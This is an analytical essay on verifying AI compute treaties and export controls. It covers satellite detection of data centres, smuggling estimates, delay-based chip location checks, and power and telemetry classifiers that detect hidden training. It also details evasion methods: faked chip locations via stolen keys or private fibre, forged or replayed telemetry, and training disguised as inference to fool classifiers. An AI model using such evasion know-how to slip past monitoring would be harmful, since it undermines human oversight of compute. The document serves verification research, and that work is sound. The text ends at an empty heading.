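Satellite images show the building and the equipment around it. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. For example, its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, and searched images of the county. They noticed a large area of cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

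The cooling units also indicate a site's size. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure implied by a permit. The researchers estimate the computers' power use from the cooling, then divide it by the power each chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the equipment, to estimate the number of chips. Misidentifying the equipment can cause large errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for the building.

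Local records provide some of the information missing from images. Data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and these permits list the generators' number and capacity. A tax-relief agreement supplied information about another site. Sales and customs records show who bought chips and which country imported them, but usually not which building houses them.

Electricity records can reveal a large load that stays almost constant day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. The verifier also needs the electricity company's cooperation, and a violator can avoid the company's records by generating power on site.

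Informants can report what no outside sensor detects, including a building's purpose and who ordered it. Scher and colleagues would protect whistleblowers, and they cite US laws for resettling defectors and former Soviet scientists. They would also allow any party to request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The accused party would have up to five days to explain itself before the inspection. Nobody could empty a large data centre in that time, but the owner of a 100-chip cluster could move it in a shipping container.

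### The limit near 10 megawatts

All these traces weaken as the site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 m² | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus mines and heavy industry |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus many commercial buildings |
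| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of commercial buildings |

They conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, and that detection becomes much harder below that size.

The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes from a test of an image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be nearer 3,000 chips than 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which would determine how many buildings inspectors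 had to visit needlessly.

Some larger sites are also hard to recognise. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

### Deliberate concealment

The 10-megawatt limit applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think verifiers cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. A state could put the facility underground, generate its own power and keep the training cluster off the internet. Vibration sensors might still detect the cooling equipment, but only from nearby, so they are more useful for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

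Koopmanschap and Barten also try to estimate the maximum size of a hidden cluster. They subtract the 15.7 million chips with known owners from the total of 20.2 million, which leaves 4.5 million. They assume that further work could trace many of these and estimate that around a million remain unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that.

This bound may work against smugglers or a rogue company, but it is much weaker against a state, because Epoch AI's ownership figures do not track where chips are. A government could order a domestic company to move some of its lawfully bought chips to a secret site. The records would still show a known owner, and only a physical count of the declared chips would reveal that some were missing.

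### How soon a large run falls below the limit

With an annual efficiency gain of *g*, the 100,000-chip run from the previous section will need only 10,000 chips after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ ln *g*

This gives about 2.1 years at 3x a year and 1.3 years at 6x. At 3x, the requirement falls to 1,000 chips after 4.2 years and to 100 after 6.3 years. At 6x, it falls to those levels after 2.6 and 3.9 years.

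A violator willing to spread the same run over two years would get below the limit sooner. The run would take only 20,000 chips at the start, and that number would halve in about eight months at 3x or five months at 6x. A violator who could split the original 100,000 chips among ten distant sites would reach the limit immediately, though distributed training would waste some of the compute.

Better hardware also provides more computing power for the same amount of electricity. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support 12,400 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

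Satellite searches are therefore most useful in the first year or two of an agreement. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres, partly because training can be spread across several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if governments could account for all new chips, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement took effect.

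### What smuggling shows about tracking

That argument depends on tracking almost every chip. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is only 0.5% of a world stock of 20.2 million, so tracking would have to account for more than 99.5% of the stock to rule out a hidden cluster of that size, and more than 99.95% to rule out one of 10,000.

Existing export controls fall well short of this. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world stock and roughly a third of China's compute. Many buyers presumably own these chips, but a government that could gather a sixth of them would have enough for the 100,000-chip run.

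Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported to have left lawful channels, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handled, which gave 700,000. The adjustment for undetected cases is mostly a guess. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

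Two cases account for almost 90% of the reported total. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that was sending them on to China, but in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived. In the second case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI warns that most such allegations have not been proved in court and that some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

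Other evidence also points to large-scale smuggling. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it calls these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch AI later compared trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* rejects this claim.

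Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that nobody has built, so these figures do not refute them. Smugglers have so far faced no universal registry, and the US enforcement agency has had very limited resources. Selling restricted chips is also legal inside China, which would presumably change if China joined an agreement. The Megaspeed case suggests that simply comparing imports with a physical inventory can expose a large discrepancy.

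The smuggling routes show where tracking is most likely to fail. According to Transformer, smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country that imports the chips lawfully, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. A perfect record of what left the factory would miss this, so inspectors would have to keep checking chips for as long as the chips were useful. A registry started today also could not recover chips that have already disappeared. Unless governments find those chips and stop nearly all further losses, they will have to search for hidden facilities throughout the agreement, while those facilities keep getting smaller.

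Even repeated inspections can fail if smugglers know when to expect them. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the science committee of the US House of Representatives cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information, which found that smugglers who had notice of an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other equipment. A census that relied on serial numbers would count the substitutes as genuine, so inspectors would have to arrive unannounced or have each chip prove its identity.

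## Verifying where a chip is

An AI chip can prove its identity over a network through attestation, and the time its reply takes limits how far away it can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using this delay to detect smuggling. Researchers have since demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia H100s. According to Transformer, GPS would be a poor substitute because its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

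### How delay limits distance

The check starts at a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so the operator cannot reply with a recorded answer. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The landmark then confirms that the signature belongs to the right chip and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply.

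Suppose the chip is *d* kilometres away and signals travel at no more than *v* kilometres per second. The message has to cover the distance twice, so the round trip takes at least 2*d* ÷ *v* seconds. If the landmark measures a round trip of *T* seconds, then

*d* ≤ *v* × *T* ÷ 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If a request and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the reply therefore came from at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away.

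Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on how far the landmark is from the country being ruled out. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can't be in China. But the southern tip of Yunnan is only about 800 km from Bangkok, so a landmark in Bangkok could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 8 milliseconds.

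Real replies are slower than the formula's minimum because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. This makes the chip look further away than it is. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, because each reply time gives a circle around its landmark and the chip must be inside all of the circles. O'Gara and colleagues also describe a statistical approach that uses past measurements from each landmark to find the region where the chip most probably is.

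*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a landmark very close to a chip could locate it with high precision. For example, a landmark in the same building that received a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 10 km of it. A country-level check may be enough for an export limit, but a treaty that requires chips to stay in monitored facilities would need landmarks at or near those facilities.

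### How an operator could cheat

The operator can easily delay a reply, but this only makes the chip look further away. A chip in Hainan cannot answer a landmark in Singapore in less than about 20 milliseconds, whatever its owner does to the network. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) objects that operators can route pings through proxy networks. That would defeat a system that relied on internet addresses, but not one that times signed replies, because the proxy still has to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature.

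If the verifier treats each reply time as an estimate of distance instead of an upper limit, the operator can fake the chip's location by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. With upper limits, extra delay only makes the circles bigger, and the true location stays inside them. The operator can still prevent the verifier from confirming where the chip is, but cannot produce false proof that it is near a landmark.

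A faster connection is a more serious problem. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) warns that smugglers could use private fibre lines to shorten the reply time. Suppose a verifier finds that ordinary internet traffic covers only 100,000 km per second and calculates distance from that speed. A 10-millisecond reply would seem to come from within 500 km, even though a chip with a direct private line could be almost 1,000 km away. Using the physical limit instead removes this loophole but makes the check less precise. To be safe against radio links and newer types of fibre, the verifier would have to assume nearly the full speed of light, so a chip that replied in 10 milliseconds could be anywhere within about 1,500 km.

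Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary could take over a landmark and falsify its measurements directly. They recommend registering each chip at a specific location and placing many landmarks near countries with a high smuggling risk.

All of this assumes that only the real chip can sign. If smugglers extract the key, they can load it into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which will answer promptly while the chip works in China. Each chip has its own key, so they would have to extract one for every chip they moved. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports location checks, concedes that software-based versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That much work might well deter a smuggling ring, but it might not deter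 a state with a specialised laboratory.

### Identifying a chip without its key

Stolen keys would matter less if verifiers could recognise the chip itself. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) tried to do this using the tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same model.

Their program makes the chip's processing units race to add one to a shared counter. Each unit records the number it reads, which shows its place in the order. The order differs from chip to chip, so after many rounds the recorded numbers form a fingerprint. A starting number, or seed, determines which threads in each unit take part and how long they wait before they start. Somebody would record each chip's fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chip was sold. Later, the landmark would send one of these seeds and compare the result with the record. It would use each seed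 only once, so the operator could not replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds. They treated eight of the ten runs as the record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip correctly 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100% (95% confidence interval: 98.5% to 100%).

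The result is promising for a small test, but a verifier's task would be harder. The program only had to choose the closest match among 24 registered chips. A verifier would also have to reject chips that had never been registered and compare fingerprints across millions of chips. Tee and Happel say they still need to test whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use.

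Timing is an even bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark has to subtract from the total to find the signal's travel time. An operator who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to move the chip 2,900 km further away without changing the total. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an operator might do this by overclocking the chip or optimising the code. Sending a separate ping would not help, because a decoy with the stolen key could answer it while the real chip computed the fingerprint abroad.

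Registration would also occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours while its fingerprints are recorded, assuming eight runs per seed and a new seed every day for five years. Chips already in use would need to be registered the same way under supervision, since an operator could otherwise register the wrong chip.

### Chips that do not reply

A chip can respond only when it is installed, switched on and connected to a network. The method therefore cannot locate chips in storage or in transit, which is when smugglers usually divert them, according to investigations that Transformer cites. Missing responses may still reveal a problem. If a registry shows that 1,000 chips should have started responding from Malaysia by a certain date and they have not, an inspector knows where to ask questions.

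But when a chip stops responding, the reason is often innocent. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s in which the operator physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, an operator with a million chips would replace 4,500 a year, or about 12 a day. It could report stolen chips as broken unless it had to hand over the broken ones. Idle servers and network failures would also cause false alarms.

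A location check also does not show who is using a chip or what for. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. These chips would pass every location check. Under a cap or ban on training, inspectors could use a chip's location only to know where to carry out the other checks.

### Inspections and sworn declarations

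An inspector can count chips that are switched off, but visits are expensive and inspectors can be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the Supermicro case, in which the defendants allegedly sent real servers to China and filled a site with non-working copies bearing manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly pretended to work for the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that companies submit their representatives' credentials in advance and that inspectors check them on arrival. Inspectors should also test whether the equipment works, and could have a powered-on chip sign a message, which a dummy server could not do.

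Inspectors also need to know which chips should be at a site. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, has records of shipments but does not generally require companies to keep an inventory of what is on site.

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Forged papers and hidden owners |
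| Live or fixed video | Medium | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| On-site inspection | High | Cost, and dummy equipment |
| Random return request | High | Needs a registry and secure places to receive chips |
| Delay-based check | High | Chips that are off, and stolen keys |

These ratings are judgements, not measured detection rates, and they concern methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

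The least familiar method is the return request, in which BIS would choose a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby US embassy or other office. This would work even if the chip was switched off. If 3% of chips were missing, 100 random requests would have a 95% chance of selecting at least one missing chip. If only 0.5% were missing, the same chance would require about 600 requests. Staff would still have to recognise fake or relabelled chips.

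Sworn declarations are much cheaper. A company officer states where the chips are, and prosecutors can act if the statement proves false. This gives an honest firm a reason to keep good records, but it does not help find a shell company that has already disappeared, and a declaration from a rival government would provide little assurance.

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared the options and their costs. It concluded that pings and physical inspections are the two best methods, and that pings are more cost-effective. It recommended relying mainly on pings, supported by a small number of inspections.

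IAPS's cost estimate supports the same conclusion. Avellar and Grunewald, one of whom works at IAPS, report that the estimate is under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Transformer explains the landmark figure as the cost of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. The highest annual figure is 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case, which was $2.5 billion. The estimate does not cover the staff who would investigate suspicious results.

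CSET's recommendation is convincing for export controls, where the main opponent is a smuggler trying to make money. It would need adjusting for a treaty between rival states, because a government might be able to extract the keys from its chips. The chips' replies would then be much weaker evidence of their location, and inspectors would have to visit more often.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

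Nvidia already sells chips with most of the necessary functions. By December 2025, according to TRT World, the company had privately demonstrated optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It released the software, called Fleet Intelligence, for data-centre operators to monitor their chips. According to the news site Infobae, Nvidia told Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

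According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the operator installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool supports the Hopper generation of chips, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Only the two newer generations get cryptographic attestation through the tool, so its evidence about the identity of an H100 or H200 is weaker.

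On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. They will have to use it to show US government auditors where their chips are, The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery.

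Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide, or perhaps 1% if most of the covered GPUs are newer, faster chips. The number of chips covered also does not show how well the tool detects diversion, and Nvidia has not published a test in which somebody moved a chip and tried to hide the move. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained how it will verify locations during audits. It has also not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

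The requirement will probably have the most effect on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. A smuggler who never registers a chip, or who buys through a distributor and never deals with Nvidia again, has no reason to install the program.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers have been trying to make location checks compulsory since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. A bipartisan group of eight members introduced a House version on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025).

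The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require advanced AI chips to have a means of verifying their location before they are exported. A 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee, would apply the same requirement when a chip moves between foreign countries or is transferred within one. Licence holders would also have to promptly report any credible information that a chip was not where it was supposed to be. A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) calls for an assessment of which other security mechanisms would be effective and what they would cost.

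The bill leaves the choice of method open, requiring only that it be "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. According to Infobae, which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, site inspections, sworn declarations or signals from the chip would all be acceptable. The bill's effect would therefore depend heavily on which of these the Commerce Department accepted. If it accepted sworn declarations alone, exporters could comply without physically checking where their chips are.

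The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Standard reported that it had not become law by the end of November, but that several lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill.

The sponsors argue that China depends on smuggled American chips and that existing controls do not stop the smuggling. John Moolenaar, one of the sponsors, chairs the House committee on competition with China, which concluded that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, he presents the bill as a way to protect American industry and limit adversaries' access to computing power. Epoch AI's estimate supports the claim that smuggling is a large problem, but it does not measure how much of it a location check would stop.

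Supporters also say the intrusion would be small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that operators already track the power and temperature of every chip, and that companies would hold the location data and alert the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It says it is reasonable to check that a chip stays within a 50-mile radius. A ping could establish this only if a landmark at the centre of that circle received a reply within about 0.8 milliseconds, so each data centre would need a landmark very close by. Checking which country a chip is in would be much easier.

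The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposes the bill. In a July 2025 letter with other industry groups, it called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026, according to Infobae, it described the requirements as new, untested and possibly unworkable. Critics also doubt that companies can meet the deadline of 180 days after enactment, since major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. But IAPS thinks a software update to existing chips could take as little as six months.

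Nvidia's own product has weakened the argument that location checks are unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could comply, though they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. The association has a stronger case when it calls the technology untested. No one has shown that a tool that finds the country of a cooperative customer's chip also works against someone with a private fibre line or a stolen key. Hoefer also argues that honest companies would bear most of the cost while smugglers found other routes, which is plausible as long as unregistered chips remain easy to sell.

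China objects for a different reason. In the summer of 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues", claiming that the company's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain back doors or "kill switches". Some American analysts are also concerned, for commercial reasons. In *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, asks whether such measures would preserve or erode foreign trust in US technology, and Transformer notes that customers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Huawei.

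A delay-based check requires neither a back door nor a way to switch off the chip, and it does not expose the data being processed. It could reveal even less if the chip measured the delays itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a design in which the chip works out its own location and reports only that it is in a permitted area. But a foreign government would still have to trust that the software did nothing else, and American politicians have given it some reason to doubt this. The Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, but Foster says he will propose a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

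## Telling training from inference by power and telemetry

A chip that passes every location check could still be training a forbidden model. The verifier can check for this by looking at the chip's power draw, because every calculation uses electricity, preferably without seeing the operator's code or data. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart doubted that this would work against a state. They thought it would be more feasible if the operator gave the verifier temporary access to its code, which would provide correctly labelled examples of each kind of work. The 2026 experiments collected such examples in the laboratory.

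### The physical trace of training

The current into an AI chip depends on what the chip is calculating. During training's forward and backward passes, the chip multiplies large matrices almost continuously, and the current stays fairly level. To update each parameter, the chip then fetches the old value and the gradient from memory, does a little arithmetic and writes back the result. Gargiulo and his co-author Gabriel Kulp expect memory speed to limit this stage, so much of the arithmetic hardware waits and the current briefly dips. Inference doesn't update parameters, so it lacks this dip.

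Training on many chips leaves a second trace because the chips draw less power while exchanging gradients than while calculating. According to published measurements cited in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, this cycle repeats about once a second, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. Data-centre engineers already have to plan for these swings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes an earlier study of language models in cloud data centres, which found that the chips' power peaks coincide during training. This left about 3% of power capacity spare for extra servers, compared with about 21% for inference.

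The average power level is a less reliable sign, because it varies with batch size as well as the type of work. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is also ambiguous. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari found a balance typical of training in 35% of the 286 non-training configurations they tested. A verifier therefore needs to see how the signal changes over time.

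### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Gargiulo and Kulp use the same general method as Rahman and Tajdari. Both teams cut each recording into short windows, usually 5 to 60 seconds long, and reduce each window to a list of numbers called features. These describe, for example, how much of the signal lies in each frequency band, how strongly it repeats, and how much of the window is quiet.

A random forest then classifies the features. It consists of several hundred decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. The trees' combined results give a probability. The training algorithm builds the trees from labelled examples by choosing the tests that best separate the classes. Both studies use one forest to determine whether the work is AI, then a second to determine whether AI work is training or inference. The second forest does not use absolute power levels,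 so an operator cannot change the result simply by making the chip draw more or less power.

The verifier chooses how high the probability of training must be before it raises an alarm, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed training.

The results depend heavily on which disguises were in the classifier's training data. A classifier trained on examples of a disguise can detect it again fairly easily. A harder test is to leave out every example of one disguise, train the classifier on the rest, and check whether it detects the one left out. This test is also more realistic, because an operator who wants to cheat will presumably look for a disguise the verifier has not thought of.

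### Reading the chip's own telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia's chips already provide: processor use, memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the chip and its host computer. They did so once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop model to the B200. Taking these readings does not noticeably slow the chip, whereas Nvidia's more detailed profiling tool, which another team used to identify inference workloads, makes a program take 13 to 54 times as long.

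Across all runs, the classifier was 98.2% accurate. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others, which would produce many false alarms across a large fleet. Gargiulo and Kulp describe the 98.2% as the average across twenty families of disguised training, but it also covers ordinary work. When Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on families it had never seen, its accuracy averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if they included disguises designed with knowledge of how the classifier worked.

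In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new disguises to exploit the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained it on the results. The first classifier, trained only on ordinary work, completely missed one family of disguises and fully detected others. Classifiers always detected disguises they had been trained on. For other disguises, excluding those designed with inside knowledge, the average detection rate for each family ranged from 59% to 100%.

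The hardest family, with a detection rate of 42.6%, hid a light form of fine-tuning among a large amount of inference, and its designer could examine an earlier version of the classifier. This figure matters more than the average because an operator can choose the best disguise. Rahman and Tajdari regard this access as a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the classifier from the regulator. It may be less unusual under a treaty, since a state would probably want to inspect any monitoring software before allowing it into its data centres.

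The results were better when training used several chips. Rahman and Tajdari tested four families of methods for disguising training on servers with up to eight GPUs. They detected at least 99.6% of the disguised training in each family, even when the classifier had not been trained on that family. They attribute this to the distinctive traffic between chips. That seems plausible, but none of the nine readings directly measures traffic on the fast links between GPUs, so the classifier must have relied on the traffic's indirect effects.

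They also argue that disguising a frontier-scale run would cost too much to be worthwhile, but they did not measure how much each disguise slowed training. All their disguises used a standard programming framework, so they do not know how well an operator could disguise training by rewriting the low-level code that runs on the chip.

### Measuring the current from outside

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cables of one H200 GPU and took about 10 million readings a second. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, in inference and in three kinds of training, and recorded each combination ten times. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads ten times each, for a total of 930 five-second traces.

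The classifier was right 97% of the time, while always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. A slower probe may be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in every 256 readings.

They then recorded 680 more traces, training each model under four kinds of disguise. The table shows the share of these traces that the classifier labelled as training, with 95% confidence intervals across the 17 models.

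| Disguise | Classifier had seen no disguises | Had seen the other three | Had seen all four, but not this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered parameter update | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slower pace of work | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Light fine-tuning mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |

The last disguise resembles the one that was hardest to detect by telemetry. It works because the parameter update takes up so little of the five seconds that it barely affects features calculated over the whole window. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the update itself. It compares the lowest current in the window, averaged over 20 milliseconds, with the typical current:

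depth of dip = 1 − (lowest current ÷ median current)

If the dip is deep enough and has the low-frequency pattern of an update, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The rule raised detection to 98–100% for a classifier trained on the other three disguises.

This figure does not show how well Gargiulo and Kulp would do against a new disguise, because they designed the rule after seeing which disguise had worked. They also set the rule's threshold so that the rule caused no extra false alarms on their existing recordings. On recordings they had not used to set the threshold, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of the classifier and 2.5 for another.

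The slowdown caused by the disguises is perhaps the more useful result for a treaty. On the four models for which it was reported, training speed fell by 28% to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time. If the same slowdown applied at frontier scale, the run of 14.5 million chip-days described earlier would need about 20 million to 47 million. The operator would have to use more chips or train for longer, and either would give the verifier more opportunities to notice. The light fine-tuning in the hardest disguise also changes only a small part of a model, so it could adapt an existing model but is a poor way to train a new one from scratch. A cap on very large runs would probably still work despite this disguise, but a ban on all training would have to address it.

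The recordings were also simpler than real work. In all of the inference traces, the models read prompts but did not generate text, and every training trace contained at least one complete update. Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne used more varied recordings in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He ran a version of the same classifier over a day of recordings in which a small language model generated text, with training hidden in episodes of five seconds to four minutes. The classifier detected all 188 scored episodes, although it had not been trained on that kind of disguise. However, he had fitted it to the same chip, which a verifier could not always do. He mainly proposes comparing the GPU's supply current with recordings of the work that the operator has declared.

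### Choosing between telemetry and a probe

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. An operator could also record telemetry during permitted work and replay it later while training, and no classifier could detect the training from those readings.

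Whether a verifier can trust telemetry depends on who might be cheating. Rahman and Tajdari consider a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and an operator who owns them. The customer controls only its own programs, so the cloud company can trust the readings and use them to find customers who break its rules or split a large run between providers. The operator controls all the software, so its readings are trustworthy only if the hardware protects them all the way from the chip to the verifier, and nobody has yet deployed such protection.

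The verifier's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the chip's power supply, protect it from interference and probably keep watching it on site. Telemetry also gives nine different readings from every chip in a data centre, whereas each probe gives one reading from one chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that the probe makes cheating substantially harder, because it detected the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time in five seconds, compared with 42.6% for telemetry over a longer window. This comparison is weak evidence because the two teams used different models and different versions of the disguise, and only Rahman and Tajdari designed theirs with knowledge of the classifier.

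The evidence is better for using a power meter and GPU telemetry together. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a meter and compared its total power with what the GPU reported. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Some methods of disguising the workload raised this to 180 to 230 watts by keeping the main processor busy. The extra power appeared in the meter's readings but not in the GPU's telemetry. An operator who falsified one set of readings would therefore have to make it agree with the other.

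### Timing a chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues looked for measurements that might still be useful when the verifier trusts neither the chip nor its host computer and has no probe. Their scheme resembles a delay-based location check, except that the chip must solve a new task before each reply. If the chip is busy with something else, the reply should arrive late.

They use four kinds of task, each of which tests a different part of the chip:

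- **A search** for a number that meets a given condition, which the chip can divide among thousands of parallel threads.
- **A chain of calculations** in which each step needs the result of the one before, so extra processors do not help.
- **Matrix multiplication**, which uses the same specialised circuits as AI models.
- **A memory test**, which checks whether data is in the chip's own fast memory or somewhere slower.

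The verifier repeats these tasks at random times and compares the average response time with a limit. Monfared and colleagues found that competing work and memory pressure measurably affected response times. They call the results heuristic indicators of use, not proofs.

A late answer shows that a chip is busy, but training and inference can both keep it busy. The method would therefore be most useful for checking chips that are supposed to be idle or to have a certain amount of capacity free. The tasks, particularly the parallel search, also use power and take time away from legitimate work, so the operator of a busy inference service would have good reason to object to being monitored this way.

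### How much computation power draw can reveal

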